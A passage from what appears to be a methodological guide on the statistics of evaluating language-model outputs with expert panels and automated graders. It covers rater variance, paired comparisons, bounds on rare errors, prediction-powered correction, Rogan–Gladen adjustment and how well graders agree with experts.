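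The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* also treated ratings of different items as independent, as if new people had rated each one, which removes the rater term. A follow-up paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), kept track of who gave each rating and showed that ignoring this can make evidence look stronger than it is. In one dataset, the same 123 people rated all 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.045 when the analysis kept each person's ratings together and 0.019 when it didn't. For comments that people had rated in batches of 20, keeping track of the raters increased the number of ratings needed for a significant result by up to a factor of five, from 500 to 2,500.

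Evaluators with a larger budget should usually add both items and raters. For comparisons scored by automated graders, Anand calculated that the best use of 120 scores on one benchmark was 30 items and four graders, while the best use of 1,080 scores was 108 items and ten graders. With experts, the cost of recruiting and screening each rater would favour fewer raters and more items.

These calculations need estimates of the variances, which a pilot can provide. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot in which every candidate grader scores the same items, and the same design works for experts. If ten experts score the same 30 answers, for instance, the variance of each expert's average score estimates Vr + Ve/30. A pilot with three experts would estimate Vr only roughly, so a figure from a larger study in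 the same field may be more accurate.

### Comparing two models

The difference between two models is easier to measure accurately than either model's overall quality, provided the same raters score both models' answers to the same questions. A strict rater who takes half a point off every answer lowers both models' average scores by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change. A hard question that lowers both models' scores equally doesn't change it either.

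What remains is the tendency of particular questions to suit one model and of particular raters to favour one. If Vmi is the variance of the first tendency and Vmr the variance of the second, the variance of the difference between the two models' averages is

2 × [Vmi/n + Vmr/k + Ve/(nk)]

Suppose that the variance specific to a model is 0.3 out of 0.8 for items, 0.03 out of 0.15 for raters, and all of the remainder. If the same three raters score both models on the same 100 items, the standard error of the difference between the models' mean scores is 0.17. If each model had its own three raters and 100 items, it would be 0.35.

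Extra items can't remove the Vmr/k term, so in this example the standard error would still be 0.14 with unlimited items. If raters never favoured different models, the standard error would fall towards zero as the number of items grew.

Raters sometimes have opposite preferences. In *Evaluating the Readability and Quality of Bladder Cancer Information from AI Chatbots*, Patel and Radcliffe (2025) had two consultant urologists score five chatbots with DISCERN, a set of 16 questions about the quality of treatment information. Total scores can range from 16 to 80.

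| Chatbot | Urologist 1 | Urologist 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 46 | 58 | 52.0 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 53 | 48 | 50.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 | 42 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 49 | 47 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49 | 45 | 47.0 |

The two urologists were about equally strict, with overall averages of 50.4 and 48.0, but their totals for the five chatbots correlated at −0.76. One ranked Claude first and Grok last. The other ranked Claude last, and Grok came first when their scores were averaged. A third urologist could easily have changed the order, so the averages are weak evidence of which chatbot urologists in general would prefer.

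A simple way to analyse a paired comparison is to calculate the difference between the models separately for each rater. If three raters put model A ahead by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 points, the average lead is 0.4, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.15 to 0.65. If their differences are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the average is the same but the interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.1. These intervals account for variation between raters but not between questions, which needs a separate term in the analysis. Agreement on direction alone is weak evidence with so few raters, because three people choosing at random would all favour the same model a quarter of the time.

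Kiuchi and colleagues used a paired design in their study of AI counsellors. Each expert who rated sessions with a simulated client saw all three versions of the counsellor with that client. Individual experts' scores were unreliable, but the panel rated GPT-4-turbo higher with a structured prompt than with a minimal one on four of the five scales.

Raters can also choose the better of two answers, which avoids differences in how they use a scale. Anand's automated graders disagreed much less about models when they compared answers than when they scored each one. However, a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer appeared first. Evaluators should randomise the order for human raters as well.

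### The reliability of an averaged score

Evaluators sometimes need to know how well a panel can tell good answers from bad ones, rather than how good a model is overall. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of k raters from r, the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

*PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by language models, cites human ratings of 11,075 other drawings. The expected correlation between two raters' creativity scores for the same drawing was 0.39, so the average of eight raters' scores has a reliability of (8 × 0.39) / (1 + 7 × 0.39), or 0.84.

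The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent and that new raters are as good as the existing ones. It also concerns reliability, not validity, since adding raters doesn't remove a bias they all share.

Anand uses SummEval, a collection of summaries scored by both experts and crowd workers, to show the gap between reliability and agreement with experts. Going from 10 items and one automated grader to 50 items and nine graders raised the reliability of the models' scores from 0.71 to 0.96. Agreement with three experts' ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 and stopped improving well before the largest panel.

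Experts also differ in which models they prefer, and this limits reliability. Among SummEval's experts, the variance from these preferences was 0.34 times the variance from real differences between the models. Even with unlimited articles to summarise, the reliability of the models' scores would be at most 1/1.34, or 0.75, with one expert and about 0.90 with three. Those models span a wide range of quality, so the limit would be lower for models closer in quality.

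### Errors too rare to count

Averages are a poor guide to rare, serious errors, and a small sample may not include any. For *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (2026), Ying, Zeng and colleagues took 11 common search phrases about an injury to the cartilage and ligaments of the wrist, such as "tfcc surgery", and sent each one once to four chatbots in August 2026. Clinical experts found inaccurate or misleading statements in four of the 11 answers from Copilot, four of the 11 from Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity.

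Finding no errors in 11 answers doesn't show that errors are rare. If 24 percent of a chatbot's answers were inaccurate, it would have about a 5 percent chance of giving 11 accurate ones in a row (0.76 to the power of 11). So the results for ChatGPT and Perplexity are compatible with true error rates of up to about 24 percent. For the chatbots with four errors, the 95 percent interval for the error rate is about 11 to 69 percent.

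Even a difference of four errors to none is weak evidence about any particular pair of chatbots. Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, gives p = 0.09. A paired test uses only the questions on which exactly one chatbot erred. The same chatbot erred on all four of these. If each chatbot had been equally likely to be the one that erred, the probability of all four errors coming from the same chatbot would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, so p = 0.125. Pairing doesn't strengthen the evidence here because the chatbots never erred on the same question.

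Comparing all four counts at once is more informative. An exact test of whether the chatbots share one error rate gives p of about 0.015, again ignoring the pairing. The chatbots probably differ, but the sample is too small to establish which are better or by how much.

When raters find no errors in n answers, the upper limit p on the true error rate solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. If 100 answers contain no errors, the limit is about 3 percent, and lowering it to 1 percent takes 300 error-free answers. For 11 answers, the rule gives 27 percent, slightly above the exact figure.

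The rule assumes that raters catch every error. If they flag only a share s of the faulty answers, the limit becomes about 3/(sn). With 100 answers and raters who catch half the faulty ones, the limit doubles from 3 to 6 percent. Cecil and Freedman found that a single rater caught only 21 percent of errors in medical answers. If a rater had the same chance of flagging each faulty answer, the limit for 100 answers would be about 14 percent. For 11 answers there would be no limit, because a model that erred every time would have a 7 percent chance of passing all 11 reviews. Researchers can estimate s by planting known errors among the texts.

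Patel and Radcliffe concluded that the five chatbots in their study answered questions about bladder cancer "with zero hallucinations". Each chatbot gave ten answers, and ten answers without a hallucination are compatible with an error rate of up to 26 percent, even if the urologists missed nothing. The reported kappa of 1.0 for this question adds no evidence, because kappa is undefined when both raters give every text the same label.

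Comparing two low error rates takes far more answers than most panels can read. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2 and 4 percent, evaluators would need about 1,100 answers from each model. A single confirmed error is still informative, since one answer that tells an owner to empty pg_wal proves that the model can give that advice, though not how often it does.

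### Which questions, and how many answers to each

The formula for the standard error treats the items as a random sample of the questions that matter. An evaluator can therefore generalise to small businesses' support requests after drawing 100 of them at random, but not after writing 100 questions about full disks. Scores on the full-disk questions would give no information about failed backups, even if the standard error were tiny.

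Similar questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose 100 questions cover ten incidents, with ten questions about each, and scores within an incident have a correlation of 0.3. The sample is then equivalent to only about 27 independent questions (100 / [1 + 9 × 0.3]). It would be better to cover more incidents with fewer questions about each.

Questions that work best for comparing models may be poor for measuring a model's overall quality. Anand built a test from prompts on which models' scores varied widely. In a small pilot, this kind of screening raised the variance between models from 0.0027 to 0.70, though other differences between the sets may have contributed. The same prompts can't measure how well a model does in ordinary use, because ordinary users also ask easy questions. To compare models and also measure their overall quality, an evaluation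 can include a random sample and a set of hard cases, and report the results separately.

A model may also give different answers to the same question. When estimating a model's average score over many questions, an expert's time is usually better spent on an answer to a new question than on a second answer to an old one, because a new question reduces the uncertainty from both the choice of questions and the random variation in answers. A claim about one particular question requires repeated answers. If a model recommends emptying pg_wal 20 percent of the time, a single answer will look safe 80 percent of the time, while ten answers will all look safe only 11 percent of the time.

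Kiuchi and colleagues had one counselling session for each combination of counsellor and client. They limit their conclusions to those sessions because new conversations might have gone differently. Evaluators who collect repeated answers should check that the answers are new. In Anand's study, the service that relayed requests to the automated graders initially returned stored copies for 99.8 percent of the repeats, which made the graders look perfectly consistent.

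Another check is to include two separate sets of answers from the same model under different labels. Any difference between their average scores must be noise. Anand used such pairs to test the analysis and found a false-positive rate of 2.5 percent.

### Scale points and high scores

Averaging scores from 1 to 5 assumes that each step is worth the same. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, averaging is usually defensible when the scale has at least five levels that are roughly evenly spaced. A scale for technical advice may not be evenly spaced. If 1 means "could destroy data" and 2 means "several minor errors", the step from 1 to 2 matters much more than the step from 4 to 5.

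Suppose model A gets a 4 on all ten of its answers, while model B gets eight 5s and two 1s. Model B has the higher average, 4.2 against 4.0, but two of its answers could destroy the owner's data. Reporting how many answers received each score would show the two 1s. Statisticians can also fit a threshold model, which estimates where each rater draws the line between neighbouring scores instead of assuming the scores are evenly spaced.

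A rating scale also has little room to separate good models from better ones when most answers get a 4 or 5. In the wrist-injury study, all four chatbots had a median of 4 out of 5 on the Global Quality Score, a general rating of usefulness, even though two of them had inaccuracies in more than a third of their answers. Ying and colleagues also used a 20-item checklist, but eight of the items received the same mark for all 44 answers and so did not help compare the chatbots.

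Scores bunched near the top of the scale have a small standard error, but that doesn't necessarily make them precise. If strict and lenient experts both give nearly everything a 5, the scale may no longer show how their judgments differ. Harder questions, a separate count of severe errors and more levels at the top of the scale can help. The problem is likely to grow as models improve. When Anand limited the comparison to ten leading models, differences between models accounted for only 2.8 percent of the variance in scores on MT-Bench, a widely used set of prompts.

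### Panels in published evaluations

Most published panels are small. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies published up to July 2025. Adding up their categories gives these totals:

| Number of raters | Studies |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 22 |
| 3 to 5 | 25 |
| 6 or more | 21 |
| Not clearly reported | 3 |

Other reviews also found that small panels are common. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* (2024) covers 89 evaluations by medical professionals. Of these evaluations, 48 percent used two raters and 15 percent used three. Most used 50 questions or fewer, and about 70 percent did not repeat their measurements. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review of research on patient information, found panels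 of two to five experts in 13 of 24 studies.

Two raters can show that experts can disagree, but not how much experts disagree in general. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026), a study of AI agents, makes this point about its own two human raters. Both passed all 13 planted checks, but one agreed with a panel of models on 87 percent of the items they had all decided, and the other on 69 percent. It would take more raters to know which of the two was more typical.

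Small panels are often the only affordable option, and cheaper scores can supplement them. The problem is claims that generalize beyond the panel. It is a fact that three database administrators rated these 100 answers 3.6 on average, but as an estimate of how database administrators in general would rate the model, 3.6 has a margin of error of nearly a point.

### What to report

A reader needs the following information to judge a claim about a model's overall quality:

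- the model's version and settings, the date, and the number of answers collected for each question
- where the questions came from, how the evaluators selected them, and what kind of use they represent
- the number of raters, their qualifications, and which items each of them scored
- each rater's average for each model, or preferably every individual score
- the margin of error, with a note on whether it covers the choice of questions, the choice of raters or both
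- for a comparison, the difference between the models for each rater and whether the order of the answers was random
- the number of answers at each point of the scale
- the number of severe errors, with an upper limit when there were none
- the share of planted errors that the raters caught, if the evaluators planted any

The table below gives rough guidance on panel size. The first two rows use the invented variances from earlier in this section and assume every rater scores the same 100 items. The third uses HealthBench's physician variance and assumes unlimited cases.

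| | 3 experts | 10 experts | 30 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin for one model's average (1 to 5) | ±0.84 | ±0.32 | ±0.23 |
| Margin for the difference between two models | ±0.54 | ±0.24 | ±0.18 |
| Margin for the share of criteria met | ±7 points | ±4 points | ±2 points |
| Claims it can support | The model made particular errors that the experts confirmed; one model is much better than another, if all three experts see a similar gap | One model is moderately better than another; the model's level is roughly known | The model meets a target it clears by a few tenths of a point; one model is slightly better, given enough questions |
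| Claims it can't support | Experts in general would give this score; one of two similar models is better | A difference of a tenth of a point is real | Serious errors are rarer than 1 percent, unless the panel has checked at least 300 answers and misses few errors |

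## Making expert time go further

Non-experts or an automated grader can reduce the number of texts an expert panel has to read, though they can't replace the panel. They score a large set of texts, and the experts score a random sample of it. Comparing the two sets of scores on that sample shows how far to trust the non-expert or automated scores and how to correct them.

### Screening with an expert audit

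In the simplest arrangement, non-experts read every text first and set aside any that are unclear, are off topic or conflict with a supplied source. Experts then score the accuracy of all the texts that passed, or a random sample of them. They also score a random sample of those set aside.

Suppose non-experts read 1,000 of a model's answers about database failures and set aside 200. Experts score 200 of the 800 that passed and find 20 inaccurate, or 10 percent. They also score 60 of the 200 set aside and find 24 inaccurate, or 40 percent. Weighting each group by its size gives the model's overall error rate:

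0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%

The margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Without the second sample, the evaluators would report a 10 percent error rate, which describes only the answers that read well. They could also wrongly rank a second model below the first. If the second model had the same 16 percent error rate but consistently clear prose, all its answers would pass the screen and the evaluators would report the full 16 percent.

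The audit also lets evaluators check the screeners. In this example, 36 of the 60 answers that experts audited were accurate. Some of these may only need rewriting, while others may be normal professional advice that looked odd to an outsider, like the therapists' reflections that laypeople called parroting. An expert can note which answers are of each kind, and the evaluators can then amend the screeners' instructions.

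The risk is greater when a cheap screen looks for errors and experts read only what it flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated graders that monitor customer transaction agents, puts one grader's recall at about 0.2, meaning it caught roughly a fifth of the kinds of fault present. If a screen caught a fifth of 100 faulty answers among 1,000, experts would see 20 of them and the other 80 would pass as sound. A random sample of 100 unflagged answers would contain about eight of the missed ones. The study also points out that a report of no errors from such a grader puts no upper limit on the true error rate unless people have labelled some of the same material.

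### Correcting an average score

Experts' scores can also correct the average of the cheap ones. The evaluator collects cheap scores for every text, has experts score a random subset, and calculates

estimate = mean cheap score on the other texts + mean of (expert score − cheap score) on the subset

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed this approach for machine-learning predictions in general. For averages, it is the same as the difference estimator that survey statisticians already used.

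Suppose non-experts score 2,050 answers and experts also score 50 of them. The non-expert scores average 4.1 on the 2,000 answers that the experts didn't score. On the other 50, the experts average 3.5 and the non-experts 4.2. Adding the difference of −0.7 to 4.1 gives an estimated expert average of 3.4. This is slightly below the experts' 3.5 because the non-expert scores suggest that the 50 answers were a little better than the rest. The correction removes any bias that raises every non-expert score equally, such as a shared liking for fluent text, which collecting more non-expert scores would not do.

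The standard error is

√(Vd/n + Vc/N)

where n is the number of expert-scored texts, N the number of other texts, Vd the variance of the differences and Vc the variance of the cheap scores. If both kinds of score have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of r, then Vd is 2(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.7, Vd is 0.6 and the standard error is √(0.6/50 + 1/2,000), or about 0.112. The 50 expert scores alone would give 0.141. The cheap scores have therefore added as much precision as 30 more expert-scored answers.

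At a correlation of 0.3, Vd is 1.4 and the standard error rises to about 0.169, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the cheap scores. In this example they help only if the correlation is above about 0.51.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, removed this drawback by giving the cheap scores a weight, w:

estimate = expert mean on the subset + w × (cheap mean on the other texts − cheap mean on the subset)

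A weight of 1 gives the original estimate, and a weight of 0 gives the experts' average. When expert and non-expert scores have the same spread, the best weight is r / (1 + n/N), where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, n is the number of expert scores, and N is the number of non-expert scores. The table shows the result for 50 expert scores and 2,000 non-expert scores, where the best weight is about 0.68 at a correlation of 0.7 and 0.29 at 0.3.

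| Correlation | Standard error, full weight | Equivalent expert-scored texts | Standard error, best weight | Equivalent expert-scored texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.169 | 35 | 0.135 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 0.143 | 49 | 0.123 | 66 |
| 0.7 | 0.112 | 80 | 0.102 | 96 |
| 0.9 | 0.067 | 222 | 0.065 | 238 |

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that the share of expert scoring saved is the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.7 saves about half the work, and one of 0.3 saves 9 percent.

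Real correlations are often in between. Gou (2026), in *Psy-Chronicle*, compared GPT-4o's scores for simulated counselling sessions with those of two raters trained in psychology and found rank correlations of 0.48 and 0.57 on two sets of questions. By the rule of thumb, the savings would be roughly 23 and 32 percent. Wu and colleagues found that the correlation between lay and expert scores fell from 0.74 with GPT-2 to 0.44 with GPT-3, which would cut the saving from 55 to 19 percent.

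Combining automated graders may save more expert time. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, found that single graders were unreliable but that combining them raised the correlation with human ratings by about 30 percent. The saving depends on the square of this correlation, so an increase from 0.40 to 0.52 would raise the saving from 16 to 27 percent. Their ratings concerned style and coherence, so the gain for technical accuracy could differ.

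Gao and colleagues tested the correction on six sets of machine translations that people had already scored in full. They repeatedly hid most of the human scores and tried to estimate the true difference between two systems. With a grader based on a language model, uncorrected 95 percent intervals contained the true difference about 30 percent of the time. Corrected intervals contained it close to 95 percent of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human scores alone.

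For a comparison like theirs, the useful correlation is between the difference in the two systems' expert scores and the difference in their scores from the cheaper grader. A grader can separate easy questions from hard ones well and still be poor at telling which system answered better. Having both systems answer the same questions also helps. Using separate questions raised the variance of the corrected estimate by an average of 11 to 167 percent, depending on the set of translations.

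### When the correction fails

Experts must score a random subset of the answers. If evaluators send them the answers that look most suspicious, the average difference on those answers will not hold for the rest. Most applications to AI evaluation assume that earlier results don't influence which items people score, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), though newer methods allow for such choices. Evaluators also shouldn't use the same 50 expert scores both to tune an automated grader's instructions and to correct its scores, because the grader will look more accurate on those 50 answers than it is elsewhere.

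Fifty scores may be too few for the usual formulas. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the standard test sometimes produced too many false positives when the expert sample was small. A permutation test was more reliable. It repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random to see how large a gap chance could produce.

The correction also doesn't make a small panel more representative. Suppose three experts share the 50 texts and their strictness has a variance of 0.15, as in the earlier example. With a correlation of 0.7 and the best weight, the correction lowers the total standard error only from about 0.26 to 0.25.

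Another weakness is that a random sample of 50 texts may include no rare errors. If so, the experts' scores can't show whether the non-experts notice such errors.

### Correcting yes-or-no labels

When the cheap label is "accurate" or "inaccurate", the evaluator can correct for two known error rates. Sensitivity is the share of accurate texts that the cheap rater marks accurate, and specificity is the share of inaccurate texts that the rater marks inaccurate. Then

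true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to automated graders and estimates both rates from texts that people have labelled.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used it to study Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. A program called HallOumi checked 12,175 statements about health against the web pages they cited and marked 47.1 percent as supported. Two people then checked 100 statements. HallOumi had recognised 51 of the 67 that they judged supported (a sensitivity of 0.761) and 30 of the 33 that they judged unsupported (a specificity of 0.909). The corrected rate is

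(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

HallOumi was too strict, and the better estimate is about 57 percent. The correction widened the 95 percent interval from 46–48 percent to 45–69 percent, because the result now depends on 100 human judgements rather than 12,175 automated ones.

The difference estimator gives a similar answer from the same data. HallOumi marked 54 of the 100 statements as supported and people marked 67, so the estimator adds 13 points to HallOumi's 47.1 percent, giving about 60 percent. Its interval, roughly 52 to 68 percent, is narrower but valid only if the 100 statements were a random sample. The Rogan–Gladen formula remains valid when the sample has too many supported statements, provided the two error rates stay the same.

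The formula becomes unstable when the non-expert rater can barely tell good texts from bad. The lay participants in Shekar and colleagues' study accepted most low-accuracy medical answers. Their sensitivity was 0.95 but their specificity was only 0.13, which makes the formula's denominator 0.08. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate would therefore shift the corrected rate by 12.5 points.

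Error rates measured on one model's answers may also be wrong for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The table shows each method's estimate of this difference, with two different models as graders.

| Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | Graded by Mistral Large | Graded by Gemma 4 31B |
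|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Grader's raw labels | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Weighted estimate with known labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Applying one pair of error rates to both models magnified the mistake, and the 95 percent intervals excluded zero, which made the wrong conclusion look reliable. The weighted estimate, calculated as in *PPI++*, had the right direction but overstated the lead. It relies mainly on the known labels when a grader is almost useless, so its errors tend to be less severe. Fiedler also cites simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) in which the weighted estimate was more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula, especially with weak graders.

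Evaluators therefore need some expert scores for every model they compare, including models released later. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of expert-judged executive decisions, warns that an organisation gradually loses access to the people who scored the first models. Setting aside some of the experts' hours at the start would make later comparisons easier.

### How closely automated graders match experts

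Early automated graders agreed only modestly with experts in specialised fields. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose the better of two answers to questions in their field, with 25 questions per field. The automated graders, now at least two years old, made the same overall choice as the experts 68 percent of the time in dietetics and 64 percent in mental health, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

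HealthBench reports that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, achieved a macro-F1 of 0.709 when its marks were compared with physicians'. For each label, F1 combines the share of the grader's uses of that label that were correct with the share of cases deserving the label that the grader found. Macro-F1 averages the results for "met" and "not met", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. Random marks in the same proportions as the physicians' would score 0.50. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 cases, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another.

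In the study of empathic communication described earlier, Kumar and colleagues also had crowd workers and three models from 2024 and 2025 rate the conversations. Raters answered 21 questions about empathy, such as whether a reply validated the other person's emotions. Median agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts. Crowd workers were less reliable. Gemini also tended to agree with the experts on the questions where the experts agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.67 across questions), while the crowd mostly did not (0.17).

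However, the two medians aren't quite comparable. The researchers compared each expert with one other expert, but compared Gemini with the median of all three, which is less affected by any one expert's errors. By a rough calculation, a fourth expert as reliable as the others would have a kappa of about 0.67 with that median. Gemini was therefore close to a single expert but probably not equal to one. The questions were also about qualities visible in the conversation, unlike many questions of accuracy.

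Published comparisons lag behind the release of new models. Agnoli and colleagues used graders from 2025 and Gou used graders from 2024, though both published in 2026. In *EuroExec*, one frontier model tested as a grader showed the biases already known from earlier research. Newer graders may well be better, so evaluators should test the one they plan to use on their own texts.

### Why average agreement can hide missed errors

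A grader can agree with experts as often as they agree with one another and still miss the errors that matter most. Suppose 1,000 recommendations include 40 with obvious errors and 20 with hidden ones, such as a plausible command that destroys data. Each expert independently catches 80 percent of both kinds and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound recommendations. One grader catches every obvious error, misses every hidden one and wrongly flags 1 percent of the sound recommendations. A second grader flags nothing. On average, both graders agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other, though neither catches a single hidden error.

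| Compared with one expert | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Hidden errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second expert | 89.2% | 0.37 | 16 of 20 |
| Grader that sees only obvious errors | 92.1% | 0.41 | 0 of 20 |
| Grader that passes everything | 90.5% | 0 | 0 of 20 |

Both graders have higher percent agreement than the second expert. Kappa gives a low score to the grader that passes everything, but it still ranks the other above the expert. Experts' false alarms and missed errors lower their agreement with each other, so a grader can easily match that agreement when the experts are inconsistent. Measuring the share of confirmed errors that the grader catches, separately for each type of error, would be more informative.

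Agnoli and colleagues' results suggest that real graders have this weakness. When GPT-4.1 checked AI Overviews for factual errors in general, it found none in 93.4 percent of them. For 2,065 questions, physicians had also listed specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid. Given those lists, the same grader found at least one such claim in 22.2 percent of the overviews, and in 28 percent of those that had passed the general check. Some of the claims may have been harmful without being false, but the gap is large. The grader found many more problems when physicians had specified what to look for, but rubrics can't anticipate every error.

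### Aids for non-expert raters

Besides reference answers, like those in *Beyond Case Law*, evaluators can give non-experts a source or a model-written critique. A source helps when it covers the point in dispute. In one of Agnoli and colleagues' examples, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview said to keep the child awake. A careful non-expert could have read the cited pages and found that none of them gave that instruction. But this check only shows whether a statement matches its source. The share of an overview's statements supported by their sources had almost no correlation (0.01) with its score for accuracy and completeness, and overviews without citations scored about as well as the others. Automated graders produced both measures, so noise may have hidden a weak relationship.

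Citations can also make people more confident without making them better judges. Agnoli and colleagues cite research in which people trusted answers more when the answers included citations, and say that users rarely check AI Overviews against their sources. Evaluators should therefore choose the source that raters receive instead of giving them the model's own list.

A critique can direct attention to the right sentence, for example with a note that the files in pg_wal are not ordinary logs. But a shop owner may be no better at judging the critique than at judging the original advice. An owner who always accepts the critique only repeats the critic's verdict, which the evaluator could have collected directly.

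Evaluators can test an aid by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the raters. The raters judge a mix of sound texts and texts with planted errors, including some that the aid gets wrong. Evaluators record each rater's verdict and confidence. The following results are invented.

| | No aid | With a critique |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts where the critique is right | 60% | 85% |
| Right verdicts where the critique is wrong | 60% | 35% |
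| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 4.2 |

If the critic judges 80 percent of texts correctly, raters who see its critiques will judge 75 percent correctly. That is better than the 60 percent they get right without help, but worse than the critic alone. On harder texts, where the critic is right only half the time, raters will still be right 60 percent of the time, but they will be much more confident in their verdicts.
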